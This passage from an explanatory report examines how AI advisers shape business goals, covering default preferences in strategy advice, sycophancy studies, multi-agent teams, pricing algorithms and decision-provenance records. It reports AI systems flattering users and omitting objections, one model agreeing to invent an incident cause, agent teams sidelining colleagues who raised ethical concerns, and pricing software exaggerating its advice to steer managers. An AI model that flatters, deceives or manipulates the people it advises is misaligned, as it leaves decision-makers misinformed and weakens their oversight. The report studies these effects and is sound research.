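- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralizing or decentralizing authority
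- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation or commoditization, which here means competing on cost with a standard product
- automating work or augmenting the people who do it

Each system answered each question 50 times. Almost all the systems favoured differentiation, augmentation and the long term, and they differed substantially only on whether to explore or exploit. Romasanta and colleagues call this pattern "trendslop" because the favoured options sound good in current business writing.

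They then tried to shift the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5 in two further sets of more than 15,000 trials each. In one set they changed the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was the manager, demanding pros and cons, or promising a reward. The preferences for differentiation and augmentation moved by less than 2%. Answers to the other five dilemmas moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the fashionable option and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from the order of the options, since swapping them made the favoured answer 19% less likely. This effect is not a sign of better reasoning, because the order of two options has no bearing on which one suits a firm.

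In the other set, they varied how much detail they gave about the organization, which might be a bank, a hospital, a technology start-up or a charity. This moved the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions.

When GPT-5 didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended both, such as low costs and a distinctive product. Romasanta and colleagues call this the hybrid trap, because firms that attempt both often do neither well. Hybrid advice also matters for tracing goals. If the grocery memo had recommended both cheaper food and better stores, the managers who carried out the plan would have decided the balance between them, and the chain's resulting goal would have been largely theirs.

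Romasanta and colleagues attribute trendslop to the text that models learn from, in which "differentiation" has pleasant associations and "commoditization" does not. McBride (2026) similarly argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that the strengths and weaknesses of language models both come from their sensitivity to how often patterns occur in their training data. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Park's Llama model changed its ranking of shareholders and customers in post-training, after it had learned from the text. Romasanta and colleagues tested only finished products, so they could not separate the effect of the text from that of the vendor's later adjustments.

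### Is a default a goal, a guess or good advice?

A steady preference for one option isn't necessarily a bias. A consultant who knows nothing about a client except that it must choose between the short term and the long term could sensibly say "long term" every time. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral result, but that would be odd advice if one option suits most firms. Giving the same answer when the facts call for a different one would count against an adviser. Their article describes the added contexts by industry and level of detail, and reports no case in which one option was clearly right, so it's hard to say whether 11% was too small a change. The same doubt applies to Park's food scenario, in which halting production may be the right advice even for a company close to bankruptcy.

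*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports some independent evidence about the quality of the advice. In recent tests, leading models wrote coherent strategies but had trouble adapting them as conditions changed, responding to competitors and finding a distinctive position. The last weakness matters because these systems recommend differentiation to nearly everyone.

A default could also be a prior, meaning a starting guess that the system would give up if it had better information. For the grocery chain, an auditor could separate the possibilities by changing the request in two ways. One version would add facts, for example that the chain has the lowest costs in the region and that departing shoppers complain about prices. If the AI then recommended staying cheap, its earlier advice had rested on a guess about the facts, and it had contributed only a means. The other version would leave the facts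 alone and add that the board ranks cheap food above margin. If that changed the recommendation, the AI had been supplying a ranking of its own where the request had none. A recommendation that survived both changes would be working like a fixed goal, whatever is going on inside the system. (Doing this reliably takes many repeated runs and careful controls.)

A ranking that the AI supplies in this way is AI-originated under the definition used here, even if it is sensible. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gives the example of an invented company that is about to launch an AI companion. The company's founding principles forbid features that make users psychologically dependent, but a new investor requires it to maximize daily use, and nobody has decided which comes first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended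 limits and warnings for users, on the grounds that the company's principle had to override the investor's demand. Management experts then settled the matter themselves by putting users' long-term health first, and Gemini made the same recommendation as before.

The recommendation was identical in both cases, although the ranking came from the AI in the first and from people in the second. An auditor could not tell the cases apart from the final memo alone, but could by reading the request. Clear requests also leave less for the AI to fill in. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had another AI model rate how well responses kept to the stated constraints across 30 such scenarios, and found that resolving all the ambiguities raised the score from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5.

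Answers to short, direct questions may also poorly predict what a system does in longer work. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave language models 15 standard tests of economic preferences, such as concern for others or for the environment. The models also played three games in which those concerns conflicted with their own payoffs. Preferences inferred from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but those inferred from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. This suggests that the models behaved with some consistency that the tests did not capture.

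Abels and colleagues also warn against reading every choice as a preference. A system may look selfish only because it failed to plan more than one step ahead. Similarly, an AI may recommend a quick price rise because it underestimated how many shoppers the business would lose next year, not because it prefers short-term profit.

The experiments by Park and by Romasanta and colleagues resemble the standard tests more than the games. They are good evidence that AI advisers have default preferences when a request gives little detail, but weaker evidence about how an adviser behaves when a chief executive attaches the company's accounts and works through six drafts with it.

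### When several AI agents share the work

A firm can also give a task to a team of AI agents. The agents are copies of the same model that have different roles, such as research director or cost analyst, and send one another messages. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether such a team has the same priorities as the model it is made of (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026).

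Researchers built 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethical conduct. Ten were requests to a consultancy, based on cases in which United States federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market presence and higher profit margins, goals that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects for a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation and a hospital system that could save money by treating fewer patients for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

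An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals for business value and for adherence to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured results directly, such as the percentage of sepsis cases the system missed. The table compares the scores of teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with those of a single agent, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score of teams | Ethics score of teams |
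|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 requests) | 0.55 higher | 0.48 lower |
| News recommender | 0.09 higher | 0.14 lower |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.16 higher | 0.15 lower |

Single agents refused consultancy requests more often than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, 78% of the difference in ethics scores remained. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38 on average. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, so it somewhat exaggerated the gap.

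The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a managing agent divides the work into narrow assignments, and any constraint it leaves out of an assignment tends to disappear. An agent that only projects revenue has no occasion to ask whether the plan is fair to borrowers. Herbert Simon's point that people reason from the premises their jobs supply seems to apply to these agents too. Second, objections didn't spread. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then left the objectors out of later ones. In the software teams, reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own more balanced designs. Both explanations come from reading transcripts and are less secure than the scores.

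The result is interesting for attribution because nobody chose it. The client supplied the aim of making money, the vendor trained the model to weigh that aim against harm to others, and the division of labour within the team of agents weakened that restraint. This fits the case of an AI shifting the weight between existing goals, although the shift came from how the agents were arranged, so testing one agent alone could not have revealed it. If a person designed the team, an auditor should examine that design as they would any other company routine.

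The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. Teams built from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. A firm therefore can't assume that a team of agents will behave better or worse than one agent, and has to test the arrangement it uses.

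### When the AI agrees with the person asking

All these experiments measured what a system recommends when the person asking shows no preference. A chief executive usually has one, and the request often reveals it. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This tendency works against the model's default preferences, because a sycophantic answer gives the user better arguments for a goal the user already had.

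Good advisers serve their clients' aims too. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that sycophancy is hard to separate from related concepts. If the grocery chain's board has decided to go upmarket, an AI that plans the move is doing its job. It becomes sycophantic if it leaves out a serious objection because the chief executive seems keen.

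Many AI models are more likely to agree with a choice when the user says they have already made it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. Both options were always defensible, and Parikh asked about each in turn so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Saying "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models.

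An answer can be sycophantic without openly agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists subtler forms, including leaving out uncomfortable concerns, matching the user's level of certainty, and deferring to the user's judgement when the question calls for criticism. An auditor who searches the grocery memo for flattery could miss all of these. It's more useful to ask which objections a competent critic would have raised and check whether the memo includes them.

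*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured this slant in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or predicting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning and then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because the AI also passed on useful information. So a slanted adviser can still contribute something the user didn't bring. The experiment doesn't show how far such advice moves managers in real firms.

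In business settings the response depends on the model and on how bad the user's idea is. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models from 2025 instructions with three kinds of flaw:

- A product meant to relieve loneliness across the world had to achieve "broad market adoption", which the instructions defined as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted this target, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged it.
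- A company had to move half of its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. Claude and Gemini objected that this was impossible, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek went along with the plan.
- A manager had to invent a cause for an incident in order to meet a customer's deadline. DeepSeek complied, and the other three refused.

One scenario per flaw is too few to rank the models. The results do suggest that models are more likely to pass along a poor goal than an openly dishonest one, and poor goals are probably the more common problem in a boardroom.

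Some memos are much better evidence of a goal's origin than others, because an AI's defaults and its sycophancy can push in the same direction or in opposite ones. If the grocery chain's chief executive had hinted at wanting to go upmarket, both would have pushed towards the memo that the board received. The auditor could then learn little from the recommendation about whether the aim came from the chief executive or the AI, or whether the AI had examined the chain's situation at all. If the chief executive had instead leaned towards staying cheap, the same memo would be better evidence of an AI-originated goal, because it went against the user's visible preference. The auditor would still have to rule out the possibility that the chain's accounts simply supported the move.

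### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Neither Park nor Romasanta and colleagues tested the models that vendors released in the second half of 2026, so their exact percentages may no longer apply. Park expects the constraints to remain even as models reason better, because vendors worry about liability and reputation and have reason to tighten control as firms use AI for weightier decisions. The experiments don't test this forecast.

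More recent evidence on sycophancy is mixed. In one version of Parikh's test, the user adds "right?" to a statement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" Compared with a neutral question, this made OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo 4 points more likely to agree, but made the recent GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely to. Claude models changed similarly, from 7 points more agreement in Claude 3 Haiku to 32 points less in Claude Fable 5. Other ways of stating the same preference can still increase agreement. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the option. Vendors may have trained their models to resist one familiar way of seeking agreement without removing the broader tendency to agree, though Parikh's data can't confirm the cause.

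Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Vendors also differ in how often their models challenge bad questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every vendor's models accepted nonsensical questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to challenge more than 70% of them.

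An auditor therefore needs to know which version of a system produced a memo, and to test that version. Romasanta and colleagues advise firms to record the version and keep the results of every query, because an update can change a bias without warning. Waiting can make the test impossible, because the version may no longer be available. Parikh's study ran from July to October 2026, and three of the 106 models went out of service before it was finished.

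## How far do AI recommendations move the people who decide?

An AI system's defaults affect an organization only if the people with the final say act on them. They may copy a recommendation, ignore it or settle on something in between, depending partly on how much time they have. Researchers have run a few experiments with executives, but the best measurements come from pricing, where firms make thousands of similar decisions and keep the data.

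### Executives who forecast a share price

In *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested AI advice on nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant looked at a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had risen steeply with the demand for AI, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with peers in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. Çelebi (2025) reports the results in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*.

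| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | $5.11 higher | $2.20 lower |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |

Participants were randomly assigned to consult ChatGPT or their peers, so the $7.31 difference between the two groups' changes in forecasts is good evidence that the source of advice mattered. The difference doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT alone, because it also includes the amount by which peer discussions lowered forecasts. Another group that reconsidered in private would have separated the two effects.

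The result about accuracy is weaker because all the forecasts concerned one share, Nvidia's, and its price evidently ended up below what the optimists expected. If very good news had raised the price that month, the same forecasts might have turned out to be accurate. The result about decimals is also ambiguous. Parra-Moyano and colleagues treat a very exact forecast as a sign of overconfidence, but an executive who would normally write $140 could have copied $142.37 straight from an AI's answer.

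Language models make similar errors when no executive is involved. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' forecasts extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic, and gave ranges that were too narrow. So the optimism in the Nvidia experiment probably came from ChatGPT's answers rather than from executives using ChatGPT to justify hopes they already had. The version the executives used had no live market data, and a system that can look up the news might have influenced them differently.

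Parra-Moyano and colleagues also suggest social explanations. Executives may have given ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers too much weight, and people in the discussion groups may have moderated their views to avoid looking naive. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

ChatGPT changed these executives' expectations but not their goals, so an auditor would classify it as an influence on how they pursued those goals.

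Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI input with discussion among people, as most boards would anyway, but no group in their experiment did both. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, however, describes a contest in which combining human and AI judgements gave less accurate forecasts than the AI produced alone. Csaszar, one of the researchers, attributes the AI's success to the limits on people's time, memory and consistency. In that contest, it would have been sensible for an investor to defer to the AI completely.

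None of these experiments tested a real board making a binding decision. Pricing studies cover smaller decisions, but they involve people doing their jobs with real money at stake.

### Why an adviser may exaggerate

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied hotels that get pricing advice from an outside company. The company's algorithm uses bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices to recommend a price for every room and arrival date. The hotel manager decides whether to change any prices. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while setting a different price requires opening another screen and typing it in.

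The hotels pay the company a fixed fee. The company attracts new customers by advertising how much its existing customers' revenues have grown, so it wants the hotels to do well. But changing a price takes time and attention from the manager and none from the company. The company would therefore like managers to update prices more often than is worthwhile for the managers.

Garcia and colleagues write the hotel's profit as

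profit = Π₀ − η(*p* − *p*\*)²,

where *p* is the price, *p*\* is the best price, Π₀ is the profit at the best price, and η sets how expensive mistakes are. Because the formula squares the gap, a mistake twice as large costs four times as much.

In an invented example, a hotel room is priced at €100, and the algorithm's data indicate a price of €110. If η is 1, leaving the price unchanged loses the hotel 10² = €100 in profit. The boiler has broken down that day, and the manager would give up €120 to avoid dealing with prices.

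- If the algorithm recommends €110, acting would save the hotel €100 at a cost of €120 in effort. The manager leaves the price alone, and the hotel loses €100.
- If the algorithm recommends €112, a trusting manager thinks that inaction will cost 12² = €144. The manager accepts, the price ends up €2 too high, and the hotel loses only €4.

The exaggeration has saved the hotel €96, which pleases the company. The manager has spent €120 worth of effort to get it.

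Managers won't trust the recommendations forever. Suppose they learn to expect a recommended change of €12 when the right change is €10, and so take a recommendation of €112 to mean that €110 is right. On a quieter day, when the effort is worth only €90, accepting €112 still makes sense because it cuts the loss from €100 to €4. Working out and typing €110 would save another €4, which isn't worth the extra effort.

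The company now can't return to honest advice on its own. If it recommended €110, managers would read that as about €108.33, expect to save only about €67 by accepting, and leave the price alone. So the exaggeration can persist even when everyone recognizes it. But managers who accept a recommendation copy the price without correcting it, so more exaggeration also causes larger pricing mistakes, which limits how far the company goes. In the model, it stops increasing the exaggeration when the gain from more frequent updates no longer outweighs the cost of those mistakes.

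### What the hotel managers did

The data cover nine hotels over about 14 months and include almost 6 million daily observations of room prices and about 60,000 bookings. The hotels were family-run and had about 50 rooms each, so pricing took up only a small part of a manager's week. On average, managers changed a given price once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed every seven days.

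When managers changed a price that had previously matched the recommendation, they set the new one to exactly the recommended price 84% of the time. The average across the whole dataset was 67%.

Managers were more likely to copy large changes than small ones. When the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, the share of copied prices rose to 95%. Most theories of advice predict the opposite, because a manager should check more carefully when more is at stake. Garcia and colleagues explain that only managers with time to spare respond to small changes, and these managers also have time to work out their own price. Large changes also get responses from busy managers, who just click to accept the recommendation.

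When managers set a price by hand, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of only 0.72% in the price. This suggests they expected exaggeration and discounted it. But part of the gap arises because managers take the trouble to set a price themselves mostly when they know something that contradicts the recommendation. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the algorithm multiplied changes by 1.2, so a true change of 10% appeared as 12%.

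The evidence for this bias is indirect. Garcia and colleagues didn't have access to the algorithm, and nobody can observe the best price for a hotel room. Their estimate assumes that managers judged the exaggeration correctly and that the company chose the most profitable amount of exaggeration. Managers who wrongly distrusted an honest algorithm might have discounted its advice in much the same way.

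The study compares the losses from wrong prices under different arrangements. Compared with never changing a price, the existing arrangement reduced these losses by only 1 to 3%, even without counting the managers' effort. Letting the algorithm set prices directly would have reduced them by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often and only about 10% from ending the exaggeration, so slow managers seem to have cost these hotels far more than biased advice did. These figures are simulated because none of the nine hotels had handed over its pricing. Full automation would also ignore what managers knew, such as that the chef was on leave, and the study's model suggests that such knowledge mattered more for the right price than the algorithm's data did.

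Garcia and colleagues conclude that machines hold real authority in this setting, because processing the information takes people so much more effort than it takes machines. The exaggerated advice shifted the weight between profit and the manager's time, but that doesn't mean the algorithm gave the hotels a new goal, since company and manager both wanted profit. A manager who prefers a free afternoon to a slightly better room price has a legitimate aim, and the advice worked against it.

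### What happens when a firm blocks human overrides

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. People set the algorithm's goal, which is to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialize in one part of the range, can then lower prices further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue during the study period.

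The researchers, most of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments in which the firm blocked overrides for randomly chosen products and allowed them for others. To limit the risk to the business, they began with overrides that Zalando's forecasting tools rated in the bottom half for expected profit, then ran a larger experiment on the whole range. The table shows the effect of blocking overrides. For the larger experiment, it includes only products for which managers had approved an override.

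| | Low-rated overrides only | Whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | 12 countries, 15 days | 8 countries, 13 days |
| Prices | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Number of sales | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Profit | 237% higher | No clear change |

The 237% figure is probably so large because these heavily discounted products had been earning very little. A likely reason for the poor results is that category managers chose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm could set a different price in each.

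In the whole-range experiment, blocking the better-rated half of overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-rated half seemed to raise it, though that estimate was too imprecise to be sure. This suggests that some overrides helped and others did harm, and that the forecasting tools could partly distinguish them. Huelden and colleagues propose using those tools to block only the bad overrides. That could raise profits, but the firm's own models would then determine when people may overrule its algorithm.

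The experiments measured the effect of the overrides but not the reasons for them. A category manager might cut the price of a boot because it has gone out of fashion, which the algorithm's data don't yet show. The manager might also want to clear a warehouse, or might distrust the algorithm, as some managers said in interviews. The price log looks the same in all three cases. On average, the overrides in the whole-range experiment brought in much more revenue for about the same profit, so a firm that values revenue for its own sake might want to keep them.

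### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords had shared private data through the software and had agreed with RealPage to align their pricing. According to RISMedia, a property news outlet, the government also claimed that RealPage pushed landlords to "auto-accept" its recommendations. RealPage has consistently denied breaking any law.

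Auto-accept is a setting that puts a recommended rent into effect without anyone reviewing it if it falls within certain limits. A landlord who switches it on makes one decision, and the software may then set thousands of rents, each logged as accepted by the landlord. An auditor would learn more from asking who chose the limits than from reading the log. If the landlord chose them, the rents reflect the landlord's aims at least loosely. If nobody changed the software's default limits, the vendor set them in practice.

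The two sides settled without a trial or any admission by RealPage, so the court never ruled on how much landlords had deferred to the software. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The main terms restrict the use of competitors' private data. Others concern how landlords accept or reject a recommendation, and the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets them out:

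- *Auto-accept.* RealPage may offer it only if each user sets the limits individually, including the largest permitted rise or fall in rent.
- *Overrides.* RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or obstruct the rejection of a recommendation. Landlords may still keep records of why they rejected one.
- *Incentives.* RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for persuading them to.
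- *Limits on daily changes.* A cap on how far a recommendation can move in a day must be equally large in both directions, and the user chooses its size.
- *Monitoring.* The court appoints a monitor, whom the government selects, to check that RealPage complies.

The rule about equal caps shows how a technical setting can favour one outcome over another. Suppose the software let a recommended rent rise by 4% a day but fall by only 1%. The recommendation would catch up with a 4% overnight rise in the best rent the next day, but would take about four days to catch up with a 4% fall. Whenever demand was unsteady, rents would drift above the best level, even though no landlord had decided to favour high rents. That would be an AI-originated weighting, and the vendor would be its likely source.

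The rule about incentives matters for evidence as well as for competition, because if a vendor's staff earn more when customers accept recommendations, a high acceptance rate may partly reflect the staff's persistence. In July 2026 the government proposed a similar rule for Willow Bridge, a landlord and property manager it had added to the case. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from using another company's software that required it to accept recommended rents or paid it to do so.

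A group of states argued that they could still pursue their own case despite the federal settlement (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October 2026, a court in Tennessee approved settlements that will pay renters nearly $360 million in a separate lawsuit (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

### What a high acceptance rate can mean

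The acceptance rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people put into effect unchanged. It's easy to calculate, but it doesn't by itself show how much power the AI has, because the same rate can arise for very different reasons.

Suppose the grocery chain's managers accept 90 out of 100 recommendations about prices, suppliers and store layouts. They may agree with the recommendations because they had already reached the same conclusions. They may be deferring, accepting the advice because it came from the system. Or the system may be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so managers can rely on its confident recommendations and check the rest. The numbers in the table are invented.

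| Reason for accepting 90 out of 100 | Same choice without the AI | Would accept if the advice became bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85 | 15 |
| Deference | 30 | 90 |
| Well-calibrated tool | 30 | 20 |

If the managers already agreed with the AI, it changed only about 5 of the 90 decisions. In the other two cases, it changed about 60. Managers who defer to the AI and managers who have a well-calibrated tool look the same while the advice is good, and differ only when it is wrong. Neither of the columns on the right can be calculated from an acceptance rate. One way to estimate them is to withhold the advice at random, as researchers did in a trial with judges who set bail.

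People may also accept a recommendation without forming a view of it. The average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, so a manager who leaves most of the prices alone hasn't judged them all to be right. The hotel managers copied large changes most often, probably because those were the ones busy people noticed.

The adoption rate also depends on whether the auditor counts price changes or all recommendations. At the hotels, roughly five recommendations appeared for every price change. If managers copied the recommendation in 84% of their price changes, they adopted only about 17% of all recommendations. Both figures would be accurate, so a vendor could advertise the higher one while a defendant in court cited the lower.

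A rejected recommendation can still influence the decision. When the hotel managers set their own prices, those prices moved by 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Some of that would have happened anyway, because the managers and the algorithm both respond to events such as a local festival. But an auditor who counted only the prices that exactly matched the recommendation would miss any influence it had on the others.

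Managers who accept everything an AI proposes may still be carrying out goals that their own board gave the AI. So we can't tell from a high acceptance rate whose goals prevailed, and the same is true when a board approves most of a manager's proposals.

### From room prices to one-off decisions

Pricing studies are good evidence that people follow recommendations when they are short of time. They are poor evidence that people adopt a system's aims, because hotels, landlords and online retailers mostly know what they want from a price. The grocery chain's board had to decide what kind of shop to run, including how much cheap food matters. *Deflecting the Value Compass* bears more directly on aims. In its experiment, a conversation with an AI temporarily changed people's priorities, though only private dilemmas were involved. A temporary change could still affect the board's decision if the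 directors voted the same afternoon.

Lack of attention should matter less when the stakes are high. The effort that stops a hotel manager from changing a room price is trivial compared with the cost of refitting every store in a grocery chain, and a board can spend weeks on that decision. But directors face a choice much like the hotel managers' choice between one click and a calculation of their own. They can approve the memo in front of them in an hour, while commissioning a serious alternative may take months. They may therefore approve a plan they would have improved if doing so had been easier.

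Boards also get much less practice at correcting AI recommendations. A hotel manager sees bookings arrive every week and can learn to adjust each recommendation down a little. A board that goes upmarket finds out years later whether it was right, and by then prices, rivals and the AI system have all changed, so it cannot learn that a particular system exaggerates by, say, a fifth. Directors may therefore correct for bias less well than hotel managers, even though they are more senior and have more time.

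The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* suggests that exaggerated advice is likely to be common wherever people can easily stick with a default, and mentions doctors and judges. The hotel data can't show whether this is true. This kind of exaggeration requires an adviser who gains when people act and can adjust the advice accordingly. The vendor of a general chat assistant has no obvious stake in whether a grocery chain goes upmarket, so the chief executive is more likely to have a motive to exaggerate the memo.

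A board votes only once on a single strategic choice, so an auditor has no acceptance rate to calculate and no pattern to look for. The auditor has to start from what people wrote down and what they typed to the AI, as the court did in the dispute over a plan that the head of the games company Krafton made with ChatGPT.

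## What can records of a decision show, and what do they miss?

A good record shows when a goal first appeared in writing, who put it there and how it changed before the vote. It can't show what people would have decided without the AI, and it leaves out anything they said or typed elsewhere.

### Why follow the information?

Computer scientists and lawyers call this kind of record decision provenance. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (*Decision Provenance*, 2018) define it as information about the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects, including who was involved at each step. They were writing about networks of sensors and software, such as those that manage a city's traffic, but a board paper also passes between several programs and people.

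Design-time records describe how people built an AI system, for example where a model's training data came from. Run-time records describe what went into the system on a particular day, what came out and where the output went next. The vendor of the grocery chain's AI system holds most of the design-time records, but the chain can keep the run-time records itself, along with any standing instructions its staff wrote for the system.

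Singh and colleagues argue that inspecting one model isn't enough, because people lose track of data when it moves between programs or organizations. A faulty sensor can cause disruption far away, in a system that is working correctly. A goal can also pass through models that are working correctly. Suppose the chief executive asks a loaded question, a chat model answers it, and a second model summarizes the answer for the board, both faithfully. Tests of either model would find nothing wrong, because the goal came from the question. Singh and colleagues see tracing data and inspecting components as complementary, with investigators first following the data and then examining whichever component it leads them to.

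### The grocery decision as a record

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the organization that sets standards for the web, supplies a common vocabulary for such records. It has three basic terms:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. Each draft of a memo can be a separate entity.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. It can be a person, an organization or a piece of running software, and it can act on behalf of another agent.

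The grocery chain's decision might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Time | Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:14 | Asking | Last year's accounts | First request: "How can we raise our margin?" | Chief executive |
| 2 March, 09:15 | Answering | First request, accounts, standing instructions | Four options: go upmarket, cut costs, close weak stores, raise prices | AI system, for the chief executive |
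| 2 March, 09:31 | Choosing | The four options | Second request, for a board memo on going upmarket | Chief executive |
| 2 March, 09:33 | Drafting | Second request, accounts | First draft, which proposes becoming "the region's most admired food brand" | AI system, for the chief executive |
| 4 March, 16:20 | Editing | First draft | Final memo, without a paragraph about poorer shoppers | Strategy director, for the chief executive |
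| 9 March, 11:05 | Summarizing | Final memo | One-page summary | AI tool in the board software, for the company secretary |
| 16 March, 10:00 | Discussing | Summary, final memo | Motion to go upmarket and adopt the brand aim | Board |
| 16 March, 11:40 | Voting | Motion | Resolution | Board |

The chief executive introduced the aim of raising the margin in their own words. The aim of being admired first appears in the AI's draft, and neither request mentions it. It may therefore be an AI-originated goal, unless the founder or the board had written something similar before 2 March.

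The record also shows that the AI brought up both cost-cutting and poorer shoppers. The chief executive dropped the cost-cutting option, and the strategy director deleted the paragraph about poorer shoppers. An auditor with only the final memo might think that the AI had considered neither.

The bonus scheme doesn't appear in the record, though it may be why the chief executive asked about margin. It could be recorded as an entity using the vocabulary, but somebody would have to judge that the chief executive had it in mind. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that software can't observe employees' intentions or thoughts, so people have to enter these by hand. A phone call from the founder on 1 March would also be missing.

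What the record includes can also mislead. W3C warns that using one thing while making another doesn't prove that the second derives from the first, since a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. In the table, the board "used" the final memo when it met, but the directors may have read only the summary. Whoever writes the record has to decide whether one entity influenced another.

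### What does a log need to hold?

Ordinary business software records little of this. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows who did what and when, from a decision trail, which also shows what evidence existed, what the AI did with it and what the human reviewer actually saw. To help trace a goal, a log should hold six things:

- *Aims that people stated before anyone consulted an AI.* These include dated resolutions, pay schemes and letters from the founder. Without them, an auditor can see an aim in the AI's output but can't tell whether it was new.
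- *Full requests and system instructions.* The auditor needs the attached files as well, because any of them may contain the aim. System instructions are standing orders to the AI that the person typing may never see.
- *The model version and its settings.* Nobody can repeat the request properly without these.
- *Rejected options,* with the name of the person who rejected each one.
- *Human edits,* saved draft by draft.
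- *Reasons given at sign-off,* in the approvers' own words.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends logging approvals alongside technical events, with the approver's name, reasons and any conditions. Companies now tend to scatter this information across emails and configuration files. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes another logging system, says current AI audits are particularly weak at linking an output to the specific inputs that produced it.

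Software can do some of the tracing if it has the complete conversations. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that divides a goal into a desired outcome and a set of checkable requirements. For a day in Manhattan, the outcome is an itinerary, and one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. The tool then uses a language model to find the message that introduced each requirement and judge whether something the other party wrote had prompted it.

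They applied the tool to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI contributed 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. It rarely set the overall direction but supplied a larger share of the detailed requirements. In simulated conversations, where AI models also played the users, vaguer requests raised the AI's share of the requirements from 31% to 70%. Such details can matter a great deal in a strategy memo. For example, a board may choose to go upmarket but let the AI's draft determine how many cheap products the company keeps.

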